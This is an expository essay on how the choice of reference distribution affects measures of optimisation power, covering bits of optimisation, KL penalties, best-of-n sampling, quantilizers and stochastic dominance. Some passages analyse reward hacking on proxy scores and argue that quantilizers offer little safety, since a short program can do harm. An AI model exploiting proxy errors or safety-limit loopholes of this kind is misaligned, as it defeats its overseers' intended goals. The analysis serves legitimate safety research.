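# How the choice of reference distribution shapes measures of how hard an agent optimises

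## What it means to score an agent against a reference distribution

To optimise is to push the world towards results that rank high by some standard. Researchers in AI safety and agent theory want to measure how hard a given agent pushes. Nearly all such measures depend on how likely a result at least as good as the agent's would have been with something else in charge, such as blind chance, a person or an earlier version of the same machine. The probability distribution over results under that alternative is the reference distribution, and whoever does the measuring has to choose it.

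Suppose a delivery company uses planning software to find a route for a van. Of 1,000,000 possible routes, only 100, including the software's own, are at least as quick as the one it finds. A route picked uniformly at random would therefore do as well one time in 10,000, which gives the software a score of 13.3 bits, where each bit represents one halving of the chance. When the company's drivers plan the same trip, one in 20 finds a route at least as quick, so the software scores 4.3 bits against the drivers. Last year's version of the software, which is partly random, does as well half the time, so the score against it is 1 bit.

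The van, the streets and the route are the same throughout, so whether the software counts as a formidable optimiser or as roughly what the company already had depends on what we want to know. Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, writes in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) that a measure of optimisation is "relative to what you care about measuring against". He adds that the more we assume about a system beforehand, the less its results surprise us, so the number of bits falls as the reference becomes better informed.

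### From a ranking to bits

All three comparisons use a score, which is a number, or just a ranking, that orders outcomes from worse to better. Here the score is speed, so a trip of 300 minutes beats one of 310. The company presumably also cares about other things, such as fuel, fines and the state of the cargo. If so, speed is only a proxy, a score that partly agrees with the true goal. A route that saves 10 minutes but incurs a fine equal to 15 minutes of the driver's wages is 10 minutes better by the proxy and the equivalent of 5 minutes worse by the true goal.

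With a score alone, we can tell which of two routes is better, but not how hard either was to find. That requires probabilities. *Optimization*, a glossary entry by the research group Dovetail, also notes that an ordering of states gives "how far up", while measuring in bits requires a probability measure over them. The tail probability is the chance, under the reference distribution, of a result at least as good as the one observed. It is 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001 for blind choice and 1/20 = 0.05 for the drivers. Bits of optimisation are minus the base-two logarithm of that chance, which gives −log₂ 0.0001 ≈ 13.3 bits relative to blind choice and −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits relative to the drivers. The proposal to measure optimisation this way goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and its simplest form counts all outcomes equally.

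Statisticians use the same formula to interpret hypothesis tests. Rafi and Greenland (2019), in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, recommend converting P-values, the tail probabilities of these tests, into bits, which they call S-values. They explain that a result worth s bits is as surprising as s heads in a row from a fair coin. Matching the software's route by blind choice is roughly as surprising as thirteen heads in a row, and matching it as one of the drivers is roughly as surprising as four. Another advantage of the scale is that equal steps represent equal amounts of information. Rovetta's *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) gives the example that probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 are 2 bits apart, while 0.91 and 0.94, which also differ by 0.03, are only about 0.05 of a bit apart.

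The statisticians' warnings also apply here. An S-value depends on the test and its background assumptions, and will usually change if those assumptions do. It is evidence against the hypothesis being tested, but it doesn't support any particular alternative. So 13.3 bits is good evidence that nobody picked the route blindly, but no evidence that the software searched for the route rather than copying it from a driver.

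A median draw from the reference distribution gets one bit, so a score of 1 indicates little optimisation. Altair is openly uneasy about this. A result that the reference never produces has a tail probability of zero and gets infinitely many bits, which is a problem for some natural choices of reference. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), for example, suggests that the reference could be an agent that does nothing. A van that stays parked delivers no parcels, so any delivery would get infinitely many bits against that reference.

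The larger limitation is that bits depend only on how outcomes rank, and ignore how much better one outcome is than another. The software's result is worth 13.3 bits whether the best 100 routes beat the others by an hour or by a second. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a measure that takes these differences into account. It places an agent's average performance on a scale where 0 is the average for uniformly random choice and 1 is the best the agent's own capabilities would allow. If random routes average 500 minutes, the software averages 320 and its best possible effort would average 300, the software scores 180/200 = 0.9. The score still depends on the reference distribution. If drivers who average 340 minutes replace random choice, the same software scores 20/40 = 0.5.

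### How far the agent has moved

Tail probabilities concern results, while a second family of measures compares the agent's actions with actions drawn from the reference, whether or not the difference improved the result. The basic quantity is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an action is under the agent than under the reference. If drivers take the ring road on one trip in 200 and the software takes it on half its trips, the ratio is 0.5/0.005 = 100.

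The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, taken over what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a mouse can go left or right and smells cheese on one side. The paper measures how much better one predicts the mouse by supposing it wants the cheese than by supposing it moves at random. For a single choice between two options, this equals the KL divergence from random movement. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats if natural logarithms are used. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit. One that always runs away from it also scores 1 bit, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, because the divergence measures how far the mouse's behaviour is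 from chance but not in which direction.

This is why KL divergence and bits of optimisation can differ, though they share a unit. Say the software always achieves a time that only one driver in 20 matches. Its divergence from the drivers must then be at least log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, and it is exactly that if the software copies a randomly chosen driver from among those who did so well. But if it achieves the same time by always taking one particular route that only one driver in 1,000 would choose, the divergence is nearly 10 bits, while the optimisation is still 4.3 bits. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, similarly observe that some changes to a language model raise the KL divergence without improving any score, while small, well-aimed ones can alter behaviour a great deal. They advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods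 of optimisation.

### Yardstick, limit and source of candidates

So far, the reference distribution has been used to measure how improbable a finished result was. Engineers more often build the reference into the agent, where it serves a different purpose.

A reference distribution can act as a limit, letting the agent pursue its score so long as it does not stray far from what the reference would do. For language models, the usual method is to maximise the average score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from a reference model (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, a response that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of about 2.7 over it, but with β = 0.1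 the factor is about 22,000 and the reference hardly restrains the agent. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015), sets a different sort of limit by drawing at random from the top fraction of a reference distribution over actions. Both methods keep the agent near the reference, including its faults. If one driver in ten runs red lights, software held close to how people drive may run them too.

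The reference can also supply the options. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n candidates from the reference, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The more bits a route scores against the reference, the more samples it takes to match it. For an even chance of matching the software's route, one would need to sample about 6,900 routes blindly, ask 14 drivers, or run last year's software once.

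Best-of-n chooses from n draws from the reference, so it can make no option more than n times as likely as it was under the reference. The formula commonly quoted for the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which for 14 draws gives 1.7 nats, or 2.5 bits. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound, not the exact value. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats for any n, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every answer is rare enough that the same one is unlikely to be drawn twice. Best-of-n also uses only the score's ranking of the candidates, which is why *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) calls the method "invariant to monotonic transformations".

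Selection cannot easily find behaviour that the reference rarely produces. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with coverage, which is the density ratio of a good policy to the reference, averaged over the good policy's actions. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) If the good policy always takes a route that drivers in the reference take once in 1,000 trips, coverage is 1,000, and higher figures are worse. They prove that, in the worst case, any method of selection falls short of the good policy by at least a quarter of the square root of the product of coverage and the proxy's mean squared error. With a coverage of 1,000 and a mean squared error of 0.001, that is a loss of 0.25 on a scale whose maximum may be as low as 1. Drawing more samples does not help, because the bound holds for any amount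 of computation.

Huang and colleagues average the proxy's error over responses that the reference produces, which can hide large errors on responses it rarely produces. This matters for everything that relies on a reference for safety. Suppose a proxy is wrong by an hour about one route, which drivers take once in 10,000 trips. That mistake adds 60²/10,000 = 0.36 square minutes to the mean squared error, as much as being wrong by 36 seconds about every route. The proxy looks excellent when judged on the drivers' trips, but a search through all million routes for the highest proxy score may pick the one where it fails.

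Whether a proxy is good depends on the reference, and some definitions make this explicit. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts a framework by Laidlaw and colleagues in which a proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Reward hacking then occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, the software could be reward hacking if the reference is a careful driver but not if the reference is random choice, even if it takes the same route.

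### What the reference ranges over

A reference distribution must specify what it ranges over, which "the drivers" or "chance" leaves open. In the route example, it ranged over outcomes, meaning completed trips with a travel time. It could also range over actions, such as the turn the van takes at each junction. If it ranged over whole policies, the score would depend on what share of all possible driving rules would have produced trips this quick. It could also range over the states an agent visits, which for a van are the streets where it spends its day. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives the standard definition for this last case, the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less.

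Comparing action probabilities and comparing visited states can give different results for the same van. If a van copies the drivers at nineteen junctions but takes a different turn at the twentieth and stays on a motorway until evening, its turns are mostly like theirs, but the places it visits are not. In the experiments in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), agents trained to stay close to the reference's visited states did better on the true reward in every environment, while limits on action probabilities were hard to tune in some environments.

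A definite outcome that ranks higher never gets fewer bits, whichever reference one picks. If route A is quicker than route B, every route that matches or beats A also beats B, so A's tail probability cannot be the larger of the two. The size of the gap, however, depends on the reference. Suppose a rival program finds a slightly slower route, one that 200 of the million match or beat. Against blind choice it gets 12.3 bits, one fewer than the original. Against the drivers, both get 4.3 bits if no driver's route falls between the two. The argument about A and B is also not enough for an agent whose results vary from day to day, because such an agent has no single outcome to rank, only an average of bits over many outcomes. This leaves open which other conclusions about how hard an agent optimises, and which guarantees built on keeping it near a reference, still hold when the reference changes.

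## Counting every outcome or strategy equally

The measure Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* allows different weightings of outcomes, but its simplest form counts them all equally. The tail probability is then the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For example, a pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ arrangements. If a person wants a shuffled pack in order and only one arrangement is right, sorting it counts as 226 bits of optimisation.

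Bits add up across independent tasks. An agent that lands in the best quarter of outcomes on one task and the best eighth on another has hit 1/32 of the combinations, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post points out that the same machine can therefore get very different totals. A machine that solves a Rubik's cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, scores 65 bits for one solve and 650 bits for ten. The commenter suggests using the total to measure the pressure a machine has exerted and the expected bits on a single occasion to measure its power. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, which was a single effort for its programmers but has to optimise each game afresh.

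Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant says the measure has little practical use, and another answers that it already accounts implicitly for resources such as processor cycles and memory. That answer works only if late results rank below prompt ones. Otherwise, a program that finds the delivery van's route after a week of computing gets the same 13.3 bits as one that finds it in a second.

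### What counts as one outcome

Suppose an agent can bring about any of eight outcomes and achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so it scores 2 bits. An observer then divides the worst outcome into nine equally bad versions. There are now sixteen outcomes, and still only two match or beat the agent's, so the score rises to 3 bits even though the agent did nothing different. If the observer had instead split the best outcome into nine, ten of the sixteen would match or beat the agent's, and the score would drop to 0.7 bits.

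Splitting outcomes changes some comparisons between agents but not others. Splitting the worst outcome raises the best from 3 bits to 4 and the second best from 2 to 3, so they stay one bit apart. The gap between two outcomes depends only on the ratio between the number of outcomes at least as good as each, because the total number of outcomes cancels out. But if the observer splits the second-best outcome into nine, the gap grows from 1 bit to 3.3.

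The total also depends on where the list of outcomes stops. An agent that must print a whole number, and prefers small ones, will print 0. That answer scores 33 bits on a printer with room for ten digits and 66 on one with room for twenty, though printing 0 is no harder. If an agent prefers large numbers and prints a million, its score approaches zero as the number of digits allowed grows. With no limit on digits, the score is undefined, because no probability distribution gives equal positive weight to infinitely many numbers.

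"Equal weight" is ambiguous for continuous quantities because it depends on which variable is weighted equally. Suppose a van takes between one and two hours to cover 100 km, and today it took an hour and a quarter. If all times in that range are equally likely, a quarter of them are at least as short, so the trip scores 2 bits. If instead all average speeds between 50 and 100 km/h are equally likely, 40% of them are at least as fast as the van's 80 km/h, and the same trip scores 1.3 bits.

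Statisticians and philosophers know this problem well. In *How objective is objective Bayesianism*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reviews a book by the philosopher Jon Williamson, who holds that beliefs should be as evenly spread as the evidence allows. Williamson imagines a doctor who knows only that the probability of a disease lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Under his rule, the doctor should choose 0.4, the closest permitted value to an even split between "ill" and "healthy". Häggström divides "healthy" into "susceptible" and "immune", and the same rule now gives 1/3. He says that dividing the two categories further can put the answer anywhere in the permitted range. Williamson's defence is that our language evolved to describe the world usefully, so its categories are themselves evidence about the world. Häggström calls this feeble, because the world also shapes our prejudices and nobody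 thinks we should use those in a calculation. The defence has some force for an artificial task such as chess, where the rules fix what counts as a position, but no rules fix what counts as an outcome for a van on a public road.

Very fine and very coarse descriptions of outcomes both give strange totals. A very fine description from physics gives equal weight to every microscopic arrangement of matter with the same total energy. By that count, a refrigerator that moves one more joule of heat from food at 4°C into a kitchen at 22°C adds about 2 × 10¹⁹ bits, far more than any chess program scores. Another commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. The AI vaporises the coin and then surrounds a star with machinery to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. If the description is so coarse that the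 only outcomes are "heads" and "not heads", the AI scores 1 bit for all of this.

### Solutions that look obvious

Sorting a pack of cards scores 226 bits, yet it impresses nobody. In his eighth qualification, Yudkowsky explains that people judging how hard a problem is assume a certain level of intelligence, and solutions that come to mind without effort seem probable to them. They then measure how improbable a solution is beyond the obvious ones, although a chimpanzee or a snail might never find even those. In effect, they replace the uniform count with a reference distribution centred on their own minds. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress. The machines of the time did worse than the "obvious" solutions, to which people intuitively give most of the probability, so they looked stupid however much better than random they were.

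A commenter tested the idea with two tasks that each call for an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so the output must be all zeros or all ones. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Under the uniform count, the all-zeros answer takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation and the song takes fewer, because far more files are pleasant songs than are constant strings. Almost everyone would call the song harder, though.

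Yudkowsky replied that the constant string looks easy because we immediately see a short program that prints it and can write that program with no noticeable effort. For a searcher who could only submit random strings to a black box and hear "right" or "wrong", the constant string would be the harder of the two. He proposes keeping the uniform count as the basic notion and building human "impressiveness" on top of it, with an account of how humans compress a search. This is a fair reply, but he thereby concedes that the basic notion measures how small the target is under the chosen weights, which is separate from how difficult it is for any particular searcher to find.

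### Whether a high score is evidence of an optimiser

Yudkowsky also argues that the number "plugs directly into Bayesian updating" as evidence that something was optimising, because a highly optimised result would be improbable otherwise. A commenter objected that this repeats the fallacy behind P-values. Updating requires the probability of exactly what happened, both with an optimiser and without one, whereas a tail probability covers every outcome at least as good and assumes there was no optimiser. If every optimiser that might be present achieves at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does as well only once in 1,024 tries.

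The commenter allows that the inference may hold if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Even then, the evidence is weaker than the tail probability suggests. Suppose outcomes are finely graded and an optimiser is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then only about 15 times likelier with the optimiser than without it, and any result below about 6 bits is likelier without it.

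It works better to test a more specific hypothesis, that the agent picks the best of N blind draws, where N = 1 means no optimisation. We can then calculate the likelihood of each N from the result's position in the reference distribution. A blind draw has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well as a 10-bit result. The best-fitting N for that result is about 1,000, and it beats N = 1 by roughly 377 to 1 (1,024 divided by e). So a score in bits can be turned into evidence only with an account of what the optimiser would have done.

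It is also not always clear what "without the optimiser" means. Suppose a passenger's friend is driving her to the airport in a city the passenger does not know. At each of ten junctions the friend may turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the passenger has no idea which to expect. If only one of the 3¹⁰ possible routes ends at the airport, arriving there counts as about 16 bits of optimisation relative to random turns. But the passenger expected to reach the airport whichever way the car went, so relative to her actual beliefs the arrival counts as almost no optimisation. To get the 16 bits, she has to ignore the fact that the driver has a destination while keeping everything else she knows, which she can do only if she has already identified the driver as the agent. The measure can therefore help check a guess about where the agent is, but it is a poor way to find one.

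Outcomes raise the same difficulty. A complete description of an outcome includes whether the agent was present. The eight equally likely outcomes in the earlier example describe a world without the agent, so none of them exactly matches the outcome it achieved. We can count the achieved outcome as one of the eight only if we ignore the agent and at least some of its side effects, and we have to choose how many to ignore.

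Engineers can often separate a program's contribution from that of the system around it by replacing the program and running the system again. This is harder when power and skill come together. An idiot king gets more of what he wants than a brilliant peasant, so he scores more bits. Those bits are credited to the king if the comparison removes him along with his army and treasury, but mostly to his position if it puts a random subject on the throne.

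### Active information

Uniform counting also led to an angrier dispute outside AI research. William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of an intelligent cause. In *Conservation of Information in Search*, Dembski and Marks (2009) propose a measure of how much knowledge of the problem helps a search. They let p be the chance that blind search succeeds and q the chance that the actual search does. They call −log₂ p the endogenous information, −log₂ q the exogenous information, and the difference, log₂(q/p), the active information. Tellgren (2007) discusses an earlier draft in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* and remarks that they prefer to take logarithms of probabilities and rename them "information". If a search is certain to succeed, its active information equals Yudkowsky's measure in bits, calculated with a uniform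 count.

Their worked example is a lock with five wheels of ten digits each. Eight blind tries open it with probability 8/100,000, or 13.6 bits of endogenous information. Someone who knows that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to try, so eight tries succeed with probability 8/3,125, or 8.6 bits. The knowledge therefore provides 5 bits of active information. Someone who wrongly believes that every digit is odd will never open the lock, so the active information is negative infinity.

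The disputed example is a program popularised by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which searches for the 28-character line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. In the version that Dembski and Marks analyse, the program keeps every correct character and redraws the others. It has the whole line after 100 rounds with probability 0.52. A hundred blind guesses at the whole line succeed with probability of about 1 in 10³⁸, so the active information is about 126 bits. Dembski and Marks attribute those bits to the programmer, who gave the program feedback on which characters were correct. They conclude that it is inappropriate to describe evolutionary algorithms as creating new information.

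The program's active information depends on the uniform baseline. Dembski and Marks justify this baseline by Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, that we should treat events as equally probable when we have no prior knowledge, though they add that "Other baselines can be used." The same program has no active information when measured against another search that also learns which characters are right.

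*Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) had already attacked this kind of reasoning in a 2002 book by Dembski. The book relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no search method beats blind search on average over every possible way of assigning scores to options. Häggström points out that weighting all these assignments equally is the same as giving each option an independent random score, so the searcher learns nothing about nearby options from the scores seen so far. He compares it to hunting for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled pack spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

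Under the uniform model, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random. Häggström notes that, given the human mutation rate, we would all be dead if the model were true. In reality, similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, and a step-by-step search can exploit this. Dembski fell back on the claim that a designer must have made a world so favourable to search. Häggström answers that nobody had reason to expect a uniform distribution from nature. Such distributions have no special standing as models, and they rarely fit physical or biological systems well.

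Weighting every outcome equally can also make it impossible to learn about unobserved outcomes from observed ones. Häggström imagines measuring fitness at 1,000 pairs of neighbouring genomes and finding that the two in each pair nearly always have similar fitness, while different pairs differ widely. Any scientist would infer that neighbouring genomes tend to have similar fitness. Under the uniform model, however, the finding gives no reason to expect this of the remaining genomes. His review of Williamson uses the example of an image of 10⁶ × 10⁶ pixels in which every pattern of black and white is equally likely. From a normal distance, such an image almost certainly looks grey, and someone who has found three of its quarters to be solid black must still be confident that the fourth looks grey.

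Häggström titled his 2007 reply to Dembski and Marks *Uniform distribution is a model assumption*. He is right, and the point applies beyond biology. His 2005 argument concerns equal weights on ways of assigning scores, whereas active information puts equal weights on the options themselves, but in both cases someone has to defend the weights. The 126 bits correctly measure how far the program outdoes blind typing. They show that somebody supplied the difference only if blind typing would have happened otherwise.

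### What blind sampling buys

Engineers exploit an advantage of uniform sampling in a method called ordinal optimisation. The number of draws needed to reach the best 1% of options does not depend on how many options there are or on the shape of the score. Each uniformly random draw has a 1% chance of being in the best 1%, so the chance that n draws all miss is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 0.01 at 459 draws. *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), a contribution to the argument over Dembski's work, gives figures for higher standards. A 99.99% chance of reaching the best 1% takes 916 draws, and the same chance of reaching the best 0.1% takes about 9,206. The paper also quotes Thomas English, who has published on the no-free-lunch results, in defence of the "maligned uniform distribution".

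Ordinal optimisation combines random sampling with a crude model that is quick to run. Engineers who cannot test every design sample perhaps 1,000, rank them with the model and examine only the top few properly. They look for a design that is good enough instead of the best. If "good enough" means the best 50 of the 1,000, the top 50 from a useless model, which amount to a random pick, will include at least one of them about 93% of the time. Any information in the model raises that chance.

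The guarantee concerns only rank, and when good options are rare, even one in the best 1% may be worth very little. For the weasel line, suppose the score is the number of characters in the right place. Only 1.9% of random 28-character strings have four or more right, and only 0.3% have five or more. So 459 random strings will almost certainly include one from the best 1%, but that string may have just four of its 28 characters right. Only one combination opens the five-wheeled lock, so 459 random tries succeed less than half a percent of the time.

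### Strategies written as programs

The reference distribution can also give equal weight to every strategy instead of every outcome. A quantilizer, which draws at random from the best fraction q of its reference distribution, then needs a very small q to achieve anything. For example, nearly all random motor commands leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor. But if strategies are encoded in the right way, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as a perfect optimiser whose strategy must fit into n bits. Either can match the other if its n is raised by a few bits, and the size of this increase does not depend on n.

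The optimiser chooses a strategy that takes at most n bits to write down. If the encoding ensures that, for some fixed c, every such strategy makes up at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of all random strategies, then the best 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of random strategies are all at least as good as the optimiser's choice. A quantilizer that draws from this fraction therefore does at least as well as the optimiser.

For the other direction, a fixed pseudo-random generator can produce a long list of strategies drawn from the same reference distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the best 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution. With n = 10, the chance that none of the first 8,192 entries is in the best 1/1,024 is about 0.0003. The optimiser can therefore specify a strategy as good as the quantilizer's by its 13-bit position in the list, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator and the instruction to look up the entry. It will usually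 find about eight such strategies and can take the best of them.

If this is right, a quantilizer over random strategies is no safer than a powerful optimiser with a narrow output channel. Safety researchers had already considered that arrangement and found it unsatisfactory. A few hundred bits are enough for a short program that can do a great deal of harm.

The argument depends heavily on the encoding assumption. A robot that executes 1,000 steps with 10 bits of motor commands each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible command sequences. If all of them are equally likely, "walk straight ahead" has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, even if 20 bits would suffice to describe it. The argument requires a probability near 2⁻²⁰. That holds if random strategies are random programs in a code where the machine ignores whatever follows the end of a program. It could also hold without such a code if the robot's environment has the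 same effect, for instance if the robot can type a short program into a nearby computer and then switch itself off, so that its remaining commands do nothing.

A natural objection is that a quantilizer is only as safe, or as capable, as its reference distribution, which need not be uniform. Suppose people steer the coffee robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer that draws from the best quarter of what they do will succeed more often than they do. By the same reasoning, it is still equivalent to an imitation of those people with 2 bits of choice added by a superintelligence. But those 2 bits select among things people actually do with a joystick, which is very different from selecting among random motor noise. The usual argument for quantilizers, that their expected cost is limited relative to the reference, also assumes that the reference behaviour is acceptable.

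### Rivals drawn from short programs

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment, turns weights of this kind into a measure. Instead of counting outcomes, one compares the agent's policy with policies drawn from a simplicity prior, under which a program of ℓ bits has probability of roughly 2⁻ˡ. Fix a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a set of beliefs about the environment. The agent's goal-directed intelligence, in the version that ignores computing time, is then

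g = −log₂ Pr[a policy drawn from the prior has expected U at least as high as the agent's].

Because the comparison is between expected utilities, it also covers agents whose results vary.

If a program of ℓ bits does as well as the agent, the agent's score is at most about ℓ. This removes the paradox of the two ten-million-bit tasks. A program of a few dozen bits can print ten million zeros, so printing them scores at most a few dozen bits, while the song may still score high if no short program produces one. The definition now incorporates Yudkowsky's reply about programs that come to mind easily.

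But the same feature undervalues skill at chess. A short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation if it had vastly more time than the universe allows, so even perfect play gets only a modest score. A measure of practical skill has to take into account the rival programs' running time as well as their length.

If nobody knows what the agent wants, a measure must subtract the complexity of the utility function U from the score, because any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Yudkowsky raises the same worry about a random-looking sequence of 30 coin flips, which some mind might have wanted. He answers that supposing a goal must shorten the total description of what happens, including the description of the goal itself. Subtracting the complexity of U applies this test, since a utility function built to match 30 random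 flips takes about 30 bits to write down, which cancels the 30 bits of apparent optimisation.

A simplicity prior still depends on the choice of description, because program lengths depend on the programming language. But if a translator of c bits can convert programs between two languages in either direction, switching languages changes each policy's probability by at most a factor of 2ᶜ, and so changes each score by at most c bits. Uniform counts have no such limit, as the example of the printer with ever more digits showed. Still, c might be several hundred bits, which is a lot when the scores are small.

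MacDermott and colleagues keep the uniform distribution, but apply it to the actions available at each decision. They look for the policy that matches the agent's average utility and is otherwise as random as possible, which is why they call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness. As in the two-way choice, the score compares this policy's predictions with uniform guessing. If their mouse faces four passages, one of which leads to cheese, and takes that one 70% of the time, it scores 0.64 bits whether it spreads its remaining choices evenly over the other three passages or always takes the same one. The KL divergence from random movement would rise from 0.64 to 1.12 bits in the second case, because it also measures habits unrelated to cheese.

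With a uniform baseline, the score again depends on how the options are described. A mouse that picks the cheese side half the time scores exactly zero when its options are "left" and "right". Suppose the side without cheese consists of three passages, which the mouse uses equally often. If each passage counts as a separate option, there are four options, and random movement would find the cheese only a quarter of the time. The same mouse then scores 0.21 bits.

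## Two gambles whose order depends on the reference

Many agents do not get the same result every time. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) scores such an agent by its average number of bits over its possible outcomes. The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), gives an example in which this average ranks two agents in the opposite order to their expected utility, the average value of their outcomes.

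In this example, a lost parcel is worth 0, next-day delivery 3 and same-day delivery 4. Courier A always delivers the next day. Courier B delivers the same day half the time and loses the parcel the other half. A's expected utility is 3 and B's is 2. If the reference gives all three outcomes equal probability, the tail probabilities are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so the outcomes get 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. A therefore scores 0.58 bits, while B scores half of 1.58, or 0.79, despite its lower expected utility.

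Now suppose the reference is a bad postal service that loses 80% of parcels, delivers 10% the next day and delivers 10% the same day. Next-day delivery gets −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits and same-day delivery gets 3.32. A now scores higher than B, at 2.32 bits to 1.66, although only the reference has changed.

The order flips because the reference determines how many bits each step up the ranking is worth. The step from a lost parcel to next-day delivery is worth 0.58 bits against the uniform reference and 2.32 against the postal service. The step from next-day to same-day delivery is worth 1 bit against either. A always gains the lower step, while B gains both steps half the time, so A scores more exactly when the lower step is worth more than the upper one. This is the case exactly when the reference's chance of same-day delivery exceeds the square of its chance of delivering at all. The two gambles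 tie against a service that loses 80% of parcels, delivers 16% the next day and delivers 4% the same day, because 0.2² = 0.04.

Bits are not calculated from utilities, so all these scores would stay the same if same-day delivery were worth 400 instead of 4, even though that change would make B by far the better courier.

### When every reference agrees

Some comparisons do not depend on the reference, such as when one gamble has first-order stochastic dominance over another, meaning it is at least as likely to reach every threshold. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard equivalent condition that the dominant gamble's expected utility is at least as high under every increasing utility function. Economists have relied heavily on stochastic dominance since about 1970, according to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*.

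Dominance leaves many pairs of gambles unranked. A is more likely than B to deliver the parcel at all (100% versus 50%), but B is more likely to deliver it the same day (50% versus 0%), so neither dominates. If one gamble dominates another, its average is at least as high, but as Arnold and colleagues note, a higher average does not imply dominance.

With only two outcomes, changing the reference changes the gambles' scores but not their order. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out that one gamble then dominates another whenever it puts less probability on the worse outcome. A discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would be tidy without the robot one time in 2,048, a robot that always succeeds scores 11 bits, and one that succeeds half the time scores 5.5 bits. If the room would be tidy one time in four,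 they score 2 bits and 1 bit.

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, at least three, with no ties. Then one gamble dominates another if and only if it scores at least as many average bits under every reference that gives each outcome positive probability.

To derive this, we number the outcomes from 1 (worst) to n (best). Let Tᵢ be the tail probability of outcome i, and let bᵢ = −log₂ Tᵢ be its number of bits. Under every reference, the probability of getting the worst outcome or better is 1, so b₁ = 0. Since each outcome has nonzero probability, T falls and b rises at every step up the ranking.

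Conversely, any rising sequence of numbers b₁, …, bₙ that starts at zero is the list of bits for some reference. If Tᵢ = 2^(−bᵢ), that reference gives each outcome i below the best the probability Tᵢ − Tᵢ₊₁, and the best outcome the probability Tₙ. These probabilities are all positive and add up to T₁ = 1. Choosing a reference therefore amounts to choosing any increasing function of the outcomes that is zero at the worst one.

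Now compare gambles X and Y. Let Dᵢ be X's chance of reaching outcome i or better, minus Y's. X's average bits exceed Y's by

(b₂ − b₁)D₂ + (b₃ − b₂)D₃ + … + (bₙ − bₙ₋₁)Dₙ.

Every step in b is positive. If X dominates Y, no Dᵢ is negative, so X scores at least as much as Y whatever the reference. If X does not dominate Y, some Dᵢ is negative, and Y scores more against a reference that makes step i much larger than the others. Such a reference nearly always produces outcome i − 1 and almost never a better one. For the couriers, D₂ is ½ and D₃ is −½, so the result depends on which of steps 2 and 3 is larger.

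So when neither gamble dominates, whoever chooses the reference can also choose which gamble wins. This is less worrying if people already agree on part of the reference. If they agree that, under the reference, fewer than half of all parcels arrive and half of those arrive the same day, then A wins whatever exact loss rate they settle on.

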